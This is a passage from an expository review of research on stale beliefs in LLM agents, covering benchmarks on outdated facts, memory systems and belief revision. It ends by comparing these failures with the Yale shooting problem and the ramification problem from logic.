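### Facts that were true at the end of training

A model's training data is also a kind of old observation. It ends at the model's knowledge cutoff date, and the model answers from it unless it searches for newer information. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) studied when models search. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the tested models' cutoffs, and wrote two kinds of question about these events.

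One example is the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question doesn't mention him. In it, someone assembling a book on the history of programming languages wants to invite a few veteran British computer scientists to write a new foreword. Before March, Hoare would have been an obvious suggestion. To make sure each model would suggest the person in question, the researchers ran each indirect question three times with search off and kept it for a given model only if the model recommended the person every time. If the model stops recommending the person when search is on, its search has probably turned up the change.

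With high reasoning effort and each provider's own search tool, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Death, asked directly | Death, not mentioned | Left office, asked directly | Left office, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
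| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |

The median drop from the direct to the indirect question is 27.5 points for deaths and 15 points for offices. At low reasoning effort, the median drops are 40.5 and 18.7 points.

To find out why, Phukan and colleagues gave all eight models the same search tool, instructed them to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive, and recorded every query. On questions about deaths, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, the model had made no search that could have revealed the death in at least 75 percent of its failures. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search on 68 percent of these questions at low effort and 23 percent at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78 or 79 percent of the time, close to the other models.

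More reasoning helped mainly because it led to more searching. Moving from low to high effort reduced failures in which the agent ran no relevant search by 28.9 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 94.5 percent with the shared search tool.

Models check whether someone still holds an office more readily than whether the person is still alive, which is evidence against a blanket assumption that nothing changes. Phukan and colleagues suggest that this is because officeholders change routinely. Some sensitivity to how often things change is sensible, but they add that likelihood alone is not enough to decide what to check. A death is rare, but it invalidates every recommendation that depends on the person taking part.

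The filter selects questions for which the outdated fact would almost certainly produce a bad answer. This makes the failure easier to detect, but it means the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. The results do show that the models could nearly always find the change, but they often didn't look for it unless the wording of the request brought it up.

### A value that changes after the agent has read it

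In the more specific case of the café appointment, the assistant read a value that changed before the assistant used it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests exactly this order of events. An agent works through a browser in a simulated workplace. After the application has displayed the relevant value, a later request from the agent triggers a single, unannounced change to it. The agent can still return to the original page, which would show the new value. Success depends on what the agent finally enters in the application's database, whether or not it went back to the page.

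In the clinic task, the agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking portal to book a suitable session, and the session's location changes partway through the task. Claude Opus 5 did the same 16 cases under three conditions. At the confirmation step, it saw nothing extra in the first condition, a reminder to verify and a link to the session record in the second, and the reminder, the link and the current location in the third.

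In the insurance task, the agent has to approve the right payment after the policy's limit has changed:

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

As a made-up example, suppose a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100, and the limit drops from 1,000 to 600 after the agent has read the policy. The agent should approve 600, but if it relied on the old limit, it would approve 800. Each model handled ten cases twice, once with nothing added and once with the current policy shown again before approval.

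| Task | Model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claims | Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claims | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claims | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

The samples are small, so the differences need to be tested against chance. Displaying the location turned 13 clinic failures under the reminder condition into successes and never did the reverse. If the display made no difference, each of those 13 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (½)¹³, or about 0.00024. Corrected for the 12 tests in the paper, it is 0.003. Sonnet's split of 8 to 0 has a probability of 0.008, which the same correction raises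 to 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Kadu and colleagues chose that correction only after seeing the insurance results, so they report both figures. Gemini's split of 5 to 0 has a probability of 0.06. Five differing cases are too few to reach the threshold even if all go the same way, and the paper warns against reading this result as evidence that the display doesn't help.

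The clinic failures are what one would expect from an agent that assumes persistence. Opus had read the location, had no report of a change, and made the booking. The researchers note that a failure doesn't show that the agent ignored information it had, since nobody had announced the update. A human clerk might well have done the same. The cases with a reminder are more informative, because the reminder gave Opus a reason to check and a link for doing so, yet Opus followed the link in only 1 of 16 cases. The reminder may not have raised enough doubt, or the extra navigation may have seemed too much with a limit of 48 actions. The experiment can't separate these explanations or rule out that the reminder has an effect too small to detect in 16 cases.

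On the insurance claims, Opus requested the policy again after the change in all ten cases without extra information, while Sonnet did so in one case and used the outdated limit in nine. The contrast with Opus's results on the clinic task may come from the instructions rather than the subject matter, because only the insurance task referred to *the policy in force at approval*. That phrase indicates that the policy's date matters, and it may by itself have prompted Opus to look again. It was not enough for Sonnet and Gemini, which received the same instruction and almost always failed without the display. Whether Opus needed the phrase is unknown, because nobody ran the insurance task without it or the clinic task with a similar one. The tasks also differ in what the agent has to do with the value and in how many actions it may take.

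Kadu and colleagues note further limits on what can be concluded from their results. The value changed in every condition they compared, so the results measure the effect of what the agent saw before its decision, not how much harm the change did. Measuring that harm would require running the same cases with no change and no extra display. Each model did each case only once per condition. The workplace is artificial, and the changes were timed to occur between reading and acting, so the results don't reveal how often this happens in ordinary work. The table also can't be used to rank the models, because Gemini received the screen images differently from the Claude models. A clinic run with Sonnet was incomplete when the study closed, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it.

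The researchers also tested their scoring on falsified records of runs, which another AI system produced. The scoring caught 25 of 39 corrupted records and accepted 12 as clean, though the researchers dispute some of the expected verdicts. Such errors could change a close result, but they would have to be very one-sided to produce a difference as large as 2 of 16 against 15 of 16.

Liu and colleagues arranged similar changes in different material, using 40 tasks made from questions whose answers require facts from several documents. The agent reads a file containing altered text, and a control program restores the original as soon as the altered version has entered the agent's log. The agent then has an outdated reading of a file that is now correct. In one version, the next tool result includes an alert that the file has been modified, and the agent has to decide how to respond.

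*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that carry experience from one task to the next. A few rules or relationships change without notice just before selected tasks, and tool calls use up limited resources. An agent could avoid every stale belief by relearning the whole environment for each task, so the paper compares the resources this would take with those needed to correct only what changed.

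### Changes that make the plan fail

Many standard tests of tool use cannot reveal stale beliefs because nothing in them changes from outside. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes τ²-bench in this group, a test in which agents follow set rules while dealing with simulated users. STT-Arena's 227 tasks contain triggers that change the world partway through. In one, an agent has to get insulin to a clinic, and the clinic shortens its opening hours after the delivery vehicle has left. The agent can discover this by looking up the hours again. It then has to call back the vehicle and arrange a faster delivery.

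Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, completed 35.4 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 34.5 percent. The researchers also tested four models on a version without the triggers. All four did better there, and their ranking changed. This comparison comes closer than the clinic experiment to isolating the effect of outside changes, but the version with triggers also requires the agent to make a new plan once it knows what happened.

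Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified "Stale-State Execution" as a dominant kind of failure. The agent continues with its old plan and repeats the same tool calls with similar inputs, without checking the state of the world. In one of their examples, the agent keeps trying to use a route that has become blocked.

Unlike the car owner at his desk, that agent has often received a sign that something is wrong, and it fails to use that sign when it repeats the call. Every task in the benchmark included a change that defeated the original plan, for instance through a tool error or an action that didn't have its expected effect. The 35 percent figure also doesn't measure how often agents avoid stale beliefs, because some runs failed for other reasons. In some, the agent saw the problem but mistook its cause, such as by treating a new regulation as a technical fault.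 In others, it changed the plan correctly but never checked that the new plan had worked.

Training changes the behaviour here as well. Hui and colleagues edited example runs so that the agent diagnosed failures, checked the current state before continuing, and verified the result at the end. After training on these examples and further practice on automatically scored tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10.6 to 27.2 percent, about level with GLM-5.1, a much larger open model. The score doesn't separate the effect of checking the state from the effects of the other two habits.

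Sometimes the information is already out of date when the agent first reads it. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,106 tasks with unreliable tools, each solvable despite the faults. In one type of fault, a tool's documentation gives an old field name or unit that doesn't match how the tool now behaves. GPT-5.4 solved 52 percent of these cases. Across all five types of fault, the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51 percent.

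The right answer stays the same throughout these tasks, so the agent isn't missing a change in the world. If it trusts the old description, its belief is false from the start, and correcting it is belief revision. Rereading the description won't help, because the text is still outdated. Tian and colleagues add that an agent often can't tell from a returned value whether that value is current. An assistant that reopens the calendar may get yesterday's copy, which still lists the café.

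## Why do old beliefs survive after contrary evidence arrives?

Suppose instead that the assistant's stored notes contain both the old entry for the café and a later message naming the library, but it still sends the colleague to the café. The persistence default doesn't justify this mistake, just as it didn't justify ignoring the calendar notice.

The new information can get lost in four places:

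- *Retrieval.* The program that copies notes into the context leaves out the message about the library.
- *Reconciliation.* Both notes reach the model, and it goes by the older one.
- *Consequences.* The model accepts that the appointment has moved but still relies on the cab it ordered to the harbour.
- *Action.* The model's reasoning concludes that the appointment is at the library, but the directions it sends lead to the café.

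The most useful experiments record what was in the model's context or change one factor at a time, because an overall success rate doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

### A test for outdated memories

STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. In each, a user tells an assistant a fact and later mentions another that makes the first one false, without pointing out the conflict. The two conversations sit among unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In an invented example of the same kind, a user says in March that they live in Leeds and cycle to work along the canal, then asks in May for help choosing furniture for their new flat in Bristol.

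Where the user lives is a direct conflict, because both conversations bear on the same fact. The canal route is a spreading conflict, because the move makes it outdated although nobody has mentioned cycling again. STALE puts three queries to the assistant in every scenario, 1,200 in all:

- *Recognition:* does the user still live in Leeds?
- *Premise rejection:* "Which gyms are close to my flat in Leeds?" A good answer points out that the user seems to have moved.
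- *Action:* "What could I do this Saturday?" A good answer suits someone who lives in Bristol.

The benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, lists these percentages of correct answers, among others:

| Model | Recognise: direct | Recognise: spreading | Reject premise: direct | Reject premise: spreading | Act: direct | Act: spreading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
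| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |

GPT-5.4 does badly on STALE, although it correctly answered nearly every direct question about deaths and departures from office when it could search. In STALE, the new fact is already in the history, but nothing labels it as a correction.

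Every model in the table scores lowest on premise rejection, which is also the hardest test to interpret. A user who asks about "my flat in Leeds" has given new evidence of having a flat there. Perhaps they kept it, or the Bristol plan fell through. An assistant that accepts the premise may be deferring to the user's latest statement rather than holding on to an old belief, though it would still do better to ask.

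The grading may also lower models' scores. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each answer showed awareness of the conflict and of the user's new situation, so a Saturday plan that would suit any city could count as a failure.

Later scores come from a changed version of the test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the spreading conflicts and rewrote each as a team story in which one agent leaves, four others change the shared state, and the first agent returns. In the plain baseline, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 percent overall, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22.1 percent. Gemini 3 Flash both recognised the change and rejected the outdated premise in 63.8 percent of cases, whereas the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had rejected the premise in only 14 percent of the original cases. The new format probably accounts for much of that difference, so these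 scores don't establish how far models have improved.

### Evidence that never reaches the model

A memory system can store a correction and still fail to give it to the model. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) followed one software-project episode through six memory systems, and all six returned a name that had been correct before a change. Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a graph, had saved the change, but its search ranked it too low to include. Another system, a wiki that a language model writes for itself, had the change in its daily log but answered from a topic article that still gave the old name. In all, four of the six systems failed at retrieval. The other two placed the change in the context, but the model still gave the old name.

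STALE's designers made a similar diagnosis of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. The new evidence was among the 20 entries it retrieved in 77.5 percent of the recognition cases and 67.8 percent of the action cases. Retrieval therefore failed fairly often, but LightMem also gave wrong answers in 56.1 percent of the recognition cases where it had succeeded. That amounts to

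0.775 × 0.561 ≈ 0.43

of all recognition cases. LightMem got about 63 percent of them wrong, so in roughly seven out of ten wrong answers the model had the new evidence in its context.

How a system words and groups its notes also matters. *StaleBench* reports that LangMem, which lets a model insert new notes or patch old ones, missed the needed fact in 14.7 percent of queries, partly because a query sometimes matched the system's commentary on the fact instead of the fact itself. The model that read the notes answered 83.3 percent of questions correctly, which rose to 92.0 percent after the researchers identified the entity each query was about and merged the notes on it.

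Adding a memory system does not by itself solve the problem. The four other existing systems in the STALE table, all running on GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1 and 8.3 percent, below the 8.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini alone. The comparison slightly favours the plain model, because its context window was too short for the full histories and the researchers cut them in a way that always kept both the old and the new conversation.

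### Old and new side by side

The conflict can be resolved when the new conversation arrives, because LightMem then retrieves the three stored entries that seem most related. These included the outdated entry in 60.5 percent of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3 percent of those outdated entries for updating, or about 2 percent of all cases. This isn't very surprising, because "lives in Leeds" and "wants furniture for a flat in Bristol" contradict each other only if one assumes that people usually have one home.

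The outdated entry then has an advantage when a question mentions the old fact. In the recognition cases, it ranked first among the retrieved entries 88.2 percent of the time, while the new evidence ranked first 5.2 percent of the time. The action questions don't mention the old fact, and the outdated entry ranked first for them only 25.5 percent of the time. Ranking is only part of the problem, because LightMem still failed in 78.6 percent of the action cases for which it had retrieved the new evidence.

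*EvalMem* (2026) found the same weakness in seven memory systems. All seven scored lower on a dataset in which facts change than on an older dataset of long conversations, by an average of 7.3 points, and old records continued to affect later answers. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the drop is only a rough measure of the harm.

A cleaner experiment varies only whether the outdated fact is present. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave the model numbered statements and told it that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two contexts of four statements. One contained the newest answer and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated answer.

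| Model | Newest answer only | Newest and outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 | 33 of 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 | 65 of 74 |

In all 50 errors, the model picked the outdated answer. The newest statement was always present, so retrieval can't be the cause, and the models didn't have to guess which statement was newer. In a related test, increasing the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45 to 32 percent, although the newest statement was present at both sizes.

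The experiment doesn't show whether models gave the outdated answer because it came earlier or because it was familiar. The statements are artificial, and the later ones often contradict common knowledge. For example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its training data. Poikarayil and colleagues point this out and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. Familiarity can't explain every such error, since Jung and colleagues used invented names throughout and their systems still returned old values. The smaller drop for Qwen3-14B suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the model.

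STALE looked for a mechanism in the attention of two Qwen3.5 models. Attention determines how much each piece of text draws on every other piece. When the models answered correctly, the question tended to draw relatively more on the new conversation than on the old one, especially in the middle layers. The new conversation drew little on the old one, which would fit a model that compares the two only when asked a question. This evidence comes from at most 20 cases per group and is correlational, so the extra attention might accompany correct answers without causing them.

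### When an observation contradicts an expectation

An agent sometimes keeps an old belief even when the latest observation it received contradicts it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored a new observation in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one example from the paper, an agent sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and goes looking for one.

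To estimate what the agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether there is a knife on the table, and compared the model's scores for the two answers. They then subtracted the same comparison made without any history, to remove a general leaning towards one answer:

β = [score(yes | history) − score(no | history)] − [score(yes | no history) − score(no | no history)]

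A positive β counts as a correct belief if the true answer is yes and as a false belief if it is no. For a negative β, this is reversed. For example, suppose the question is whether the knife is on the table, and "yes" scores 2 points below "no" with the history and 0.5 points below without it. β is then −1.5, so the belief is false if the knife is on the table.

Before the agent acted, its belief about the outcome was close to neutral. After it acted, but before it saw the result, it held a strong false belief. Seeing the result moved the belief only slightly in the right direction, and on average it stayed false. Wang and colleagues call this "belief inertia". When they added a description of the true state of the environment to the history, the measured belief became correct and the agents completed noticeably more tasks.

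The intervention is stronger evidence than the measurements because it tests the effect of a change. But a full description of the true state may contain more than the ignored observation did, so part of the improvement could come from the extra information. The 100 cases also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose cases where the agent failed to use what it saw.

The agent's belief also differed from the one in the café case because it was an expectation about its own action and was false from the moment it formed. It therefore isn't stale under the definition used here, although Wang and colleagues call it "stale". The study supports the narrower claim that text contradicting a model's expectation can enter the context without changing what the model goes on to assume.

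One study tried to correct outdated beliefs by having the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and then restate its beliefs. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, this raised success on new ALFWorld tasks from 70.8 to 79.1 percent. For DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that the researchers only prompted, it raised success from 47.6 to 49.8 percent. Asking DeepSeek to reflect several times used more tokens and reached only 46.3 percent, so comparing observations with expectations seems to help more than extra thinking.

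### Notes that agents keep for themselves

These failures come mostly from small or older models, but stronger models also often fail to correct outdated notes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* tested 20 models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, on 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces. The agents kept their own notes on where things were and which rules applied, and 26 unannounced changes made parts of those notes wrong. After the first task that a change affected, the best model, Gemini-4-Argon, had correctly recorded only 37.6 percent of the new facts, compared with 33.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 29.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

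Those percentages include facts the agents had never learned. The paper therefore also follows 487 cases in which an agent's notes had correctly recorded every fact that later changed. In these cases, the agents were better at keeping valid notes than at replacing outdated ones. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of replacement facts that appeared in the notes rose from 21.5 to 64.6 percent, while the notes kept about 90 percent of what was still true.

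A closer look at one workplace, a file system, suggests that most of the delay in correcting old notes came from agents not having looked at the changed fact, rather than from clinging to their notes against the evidence. In 101 of the 122 pairs of a model and a changed fact, there was still no record after the first affected task that the agent had read the new value. By the fourth task, agents had read the new value in 118 pairs, and in 104 of these the notes were right by the end of the task in which they first read it.

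By the fourth task, the notes were wrong in 26 of the 118 pairs. The agent had never recorded the new value correctly in 12 of these, and had recorded it correctly but later lost it in the other 14. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new folder identifiers into its memory but left the old ones in a separate file of instructions. Qwen3.8-Max recorded the new identifiers but dropped them from its notes two tasks later.

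### When one change makes other facts false

An agent can correct the fact that changed and still miss what follows from it. In STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recognition rate falls from 92 percent on direct conflicts to 69 percent on conflicts that spread from a change in another fact, and Claude Opus 4.6's falls from 50.5 to 21 percent. The persistence default partly explains this, because the assistant assumes the ride along the canal continues unless someone says that moving to Bristol ends it. Causal repairs of the Yale problem also had trouble with side effects that nobody had listed.

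In Jung and colleagues' test, the user states the connection between two facts outright, so the assistant doesn't need common sense to infer it. For example, a user says that if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, they will switch to a medicine called Thrynexol, and later reports having high blood pressure. The assistant should now name Thrynexol as the user's medicine. In other cases, the user says that one fact depends on another but gives no rule for the new value, so after the change the assistant should answer that the value is uncertain. Using GPT-4.1-mini throughout, the six memory systems averaged 3 percent on questions with a rule and 1 percent on those without. A system got credit only if it had also answered correctly before the change.

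Several comparisons help to locate the failure:

- *The whole conversation in the context.* With no memory system at all, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3 and 4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 and 35 percent. Poor retrieval therefore can't be the only cause.
- *Only the relevant facts in the context.* Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60 and 81 percent, so models can often draw the inference when nothing else surrounds the facts.
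- *Instructions for the reasoning.* A prompt told the model to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then answer. The two systems that had already retrieved the change in the traced episode improved, one to 34 and 41 percent and the other to 12 and 37. The four that had failed at retrieval gained little or nothing.

Most of the systems used the ordinary prompt, which asked only for the value and may have discouraged the model from reasoning about the rule or admitting uncertainty. The scores of 3 and 1 percent therefore apply to that set-up and may not show the limit of what the models can infer.

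The largest improvement came from updating dependent facts earlier, when a change arrived. Claude Opus 4.7 managed a plain text file and noted what each fact depended on. After each change, it looked for dependent entries and rewrote them. It scored 32 percent on questions with a rule and 59 percent on those without, at about 70 times the cost. Using the same model in Mem0 or Graphiti barely helped, because both systems break conversations into separate facts and lose the words that connect them.

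### Knowing better and acting the same

Finally, the agent may have the right belief and not use it. Su and colleagues had already found answers that helped users prepare for an appointment after the agent's own reasoning had stated that the date was past. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on direct conflicts are consistent with this, since it recognised 92 percent and acted correctly on 71 percent. But on spreading conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 21 percent and acted correctly on 36.5 percent. A model that fails to identify the change when asked can still give advice that fits it, so the two scores don't measure successive steps of one process.

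Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the step from belief to action directly. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained decoders to estimate from the model's internal activity where it took itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each square. For an action a, the gap is

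R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here T(s, a) is the situation that results from taking action a in situation s, g is the inferred value of that resulting situation, and E is the average over the situations the model might be in, weighted by the decoded belief. Suppose that, under this belief, going right is worth 0.8 on average and going left is worth 0.2. The gap is 0.6 if the model goes left and 0 if it goes right.

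Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's belief and its action was 0.467 when it had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded belief about its position became less precise as it reasoned, so the gap didn't shrink because the model had located itself more precisely. In a separate set of 682 changes in the model's preferred move, only 14 coincided with a report about the maze becoming correct or incorrect. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but tried to move through it anyway.

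These are correlations based on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted only 45.2 percent of the model's moves in situations left out of the fitting, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a poor estimate of what the model valued. The whole maze was also visible at every step, so no belief could go out of date.

The researchers also ran causal tests, in which they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct. This switched its preference in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases where that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6 percent of cases. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6 percent of cases, no better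 than a random push. At least in this maze, the text in the model's reasoning influenced its action far more than the internal edits did. This suggests that, for an agent with a long log, a correct belief may have little effect if the text just before the action supports a different action.

Agents doing longer tasks seem to use correct notes fairly reliably. In two of the workplaces in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents fulfilled 95.3 percent of requests when their notes already contained everything they needed, and 71.3 percent when something was missing or wrong. The requests may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the notes caused the gap. Of the 24-point gap, 19.4 points came from requests for which the agents never submitted anything, and 4.6 from submissions that never got the details right.

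## Is an agent's stale belief an instance of the Yale shooting anomaly?

An example with the structure of the Yale story suggests that an agent's stale belief is not an instance of the Yale shooting anomaly. Both problems concern whether facts persist, and both involve a default assumption about changes that nobody has reported. But the unwanted Yale history includes a change that never happened, while an agent with a stale belief fails to account for a change that did. Some agents do this because they never look again, and others see the new evidence but carry on as before.

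### One server, four versions

Suppose a job is queued on a machine. A coding agent starts a server, runs some tests that have nothing to do with it, and then sends it a request. If the server is running when the request arrives, it processes the job. Starting the server corresponds to loading the gun, the tests to the wait, and the request to the shot. The rule for the request has the same form as the shooting axiom:

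∀s [T(RUNNING, s) → AB(QUEUED, REQUEST, s) ∧ T(DONE, RESULT(REQUEST, s))]

This axiom and the other Yale axioms, suitably renamed, again give two minimal histories with one exception each. In one, the server processes the job. In the other, the server stops during the tests and the job stays in the queue.

If nothing goes wrong and the agent only has to predict the result before sending the request, the task is the Yale shooting problem, and the correct prediction is that the server will process the job.

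Now suppose that another user stops the server during the tests and the agent doesn't see it. The agent's log is the same as before, so an agent that correctly predicted success before will predict it again and be wrong. Its belief that the server is running is stale, like the car owner's belief before he looks out of the window.

If the agent sends the request and gets the error "connection refused", it has to explain what happened, as the owner does when he sees the empty space. The server may have stopped, or it may never have started and the agent misread the start-up message. The first explanation calls for belief update and the second for belief revision, and the error message is compatible with both. Restarting the server will help if somebody stopped it, but not if another program has been using its port all along. When Hui and colleagues saw agents misdiagnose a failure, the agents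 had taken a tool's output at face value instead of treating it as evidence that the environment had changed.

In another version, the log contains a clue before the agent sends the request. It shows that the machine ran short of memory during the tests and closed its largest process. An earlier line shows that the server was the largest process. Neither line mentions the server stopping, but together they imply it. Working out such indirect effects is called the *ramification problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard and so also moves any spoon in the cup. According to *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), the language models of the time tracked direct effects about equally well in short and long sequences of actions, but did steadily worse on indirect effects as the sequences grew. They also did worse on conditions that were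 false than on conditions that were true. Here, the agent has to notice that "the server is running" has become false.

| Version | What the agent has to go on | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | The full list of events | Yale shooting problem |
| The server stops unseen | The same log, now missing an event | Stolen car, before the owner looks |
| The request fails | The same log and an error message | Stolen car, after the owner looks |
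| The log implied the stop | Two lines that together imply it | Ramification problem |

### What the two failures have in common

In both cases, the reasoner has no information about a relevant change and is meant to conclude that none happened. The Yale axioms include no rule that waiting unloads a gun, and the agent's log contains no record of the server stopping. Both the logic and the agent need some default assumption of this kind to predict anything.

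In both cases, counting changes is also a poor substitute for knowing causes. The two Yale histories tie at one exception each, and ranking histories by their changes can even favour the wrong one. Suppose the agent finds that the server is down and a folder of temporary files is empty. A restart of the machine would explain both, but it would also have closed every session and cleared every cache. A history in which the server crashed and somebody separately emptied the folder contains fewer changes, all of which also occur in the restart history. A preference for minimal change therefore favours the crash history, although anyone who knows what a restart does would suspect a restart.

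Even the number of changes an event causes depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Excluding such predicates requires some prior idea of which facts matter.

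Recent work on agents has drawn related comparisons. *ProRAC* (2025) links language models' errors in reasoning about actions to the frame problem, the ramification problem and the qualification problem (listing everything that could prevent an action from working). In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a language model predicts what an agent will observe next. Its prompt includes "frame axioms and persistence rules", derived from earlier prediction errors, and an instruction not to predict any change that the rules exclude.

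*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) makes the connection with belief revision. It describes an agent that keeps a *world model*, a record of its task, environment and tools, and corrects it by AGM revision when an observation contradicts it. According to the paper, current agents often do this badly and may paraphrase a contradictory tool result until it agrees with what they already believed. This is a plausible description of some of the failures in the experiments, but the paper proposes ways to measure agents and leaves the testing for later.

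AGM revision suits an agent that was wrong about the server from the start. If the server was running and then stopped, the agent needs dated beliefs like those in Pollock's program, so that it can change its belief about the present and keep its belief about the past. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of world model, the most advanced of which revises itself when its predictions fail. They allow that the world may have changed or that the agent may have discovered something it had not modelled, and they require a diagnosis based on evidence before any revision. For the agent with the failed request, that diagnosis would have to establish whether the server stopped or never started.

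But the frame problem and belief revision are much broader than the Yale anomaly. An agent can have trouble with either without making the kind of mistake Hanks and McDermott found.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Yale reasoner has a complete list of events but has trouble choosing between the histories that fit it. The agent whose server has stopped has an incomplete list, because the stop isn't on it. A better way of ranking histories wouldn't help the agent, since any sensible ranking would put first the history it already prefers.

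The logics of 1986 also leave open whether the victim is dead, rather than arriving at a false belief. An agent with a stale belief is committed to it, so it sends the request. Even a reasoner that settled on the unwanted history would falsely believe that something had changed, whereas the agent falsely believes that nothing has.

The two wrong answers are in fact mirror images:

| | What really happens | The mistaken history |
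|---|---|---|
| Yale structure, no hidden event | Server runs, job done | Server stopped, job still queued |
| Server stops unseen | Server stopped, job still queued | Server runs, job done |

When somebody stops the server, the history that is wrong in the Yale problem is what happens. An agent that believed this history would be right, but only by luck, since it would have no new evidence.

The mechanisms differ too. A language model has no explicit step for listing exceptions and comparing histories, and its behaviour varies with details that have no counterpart in the logic, such as the interface in the tests by Kadu and colleagues or the wording of the questions in *STALE* (2026). The logics are also sensitive to formulation, and Baker and Ginsberg solved the Yale problem partly by formulating it differently. But logically equivalent axioms always have the same minimal models, whereas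 a language model can give different answers to two paraphrases of a question.

The Yale problem and the problem of stale beliefs also place different requirements on a theory. Chronological minimization solves the Yale problem but misdates the theft of the car, and it would misdate an unseen server stop in the same way, so the agent would search the wrong part of the log. However, a default assumption that no unreported outside events occur can meet both sets of requirements.

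Together, these differences count against calling a stale belief an instance of the Yale anomaly. A stale belief best matches the stolen car problem, and a missed implication in the log best matches the ramification problem.

### When is a stale belief an error?

A stale belief is false by definition, but the agent may have reasoned well. Suppose that one server in a thousand stops during a test run, with no sign in the log. An agent that always assumes its server is still running will be wrong in about one run in a thousand, while one that always assumes it has stopped will be wrong in about 999. The agent can't tell which run is the exception without checking the server.

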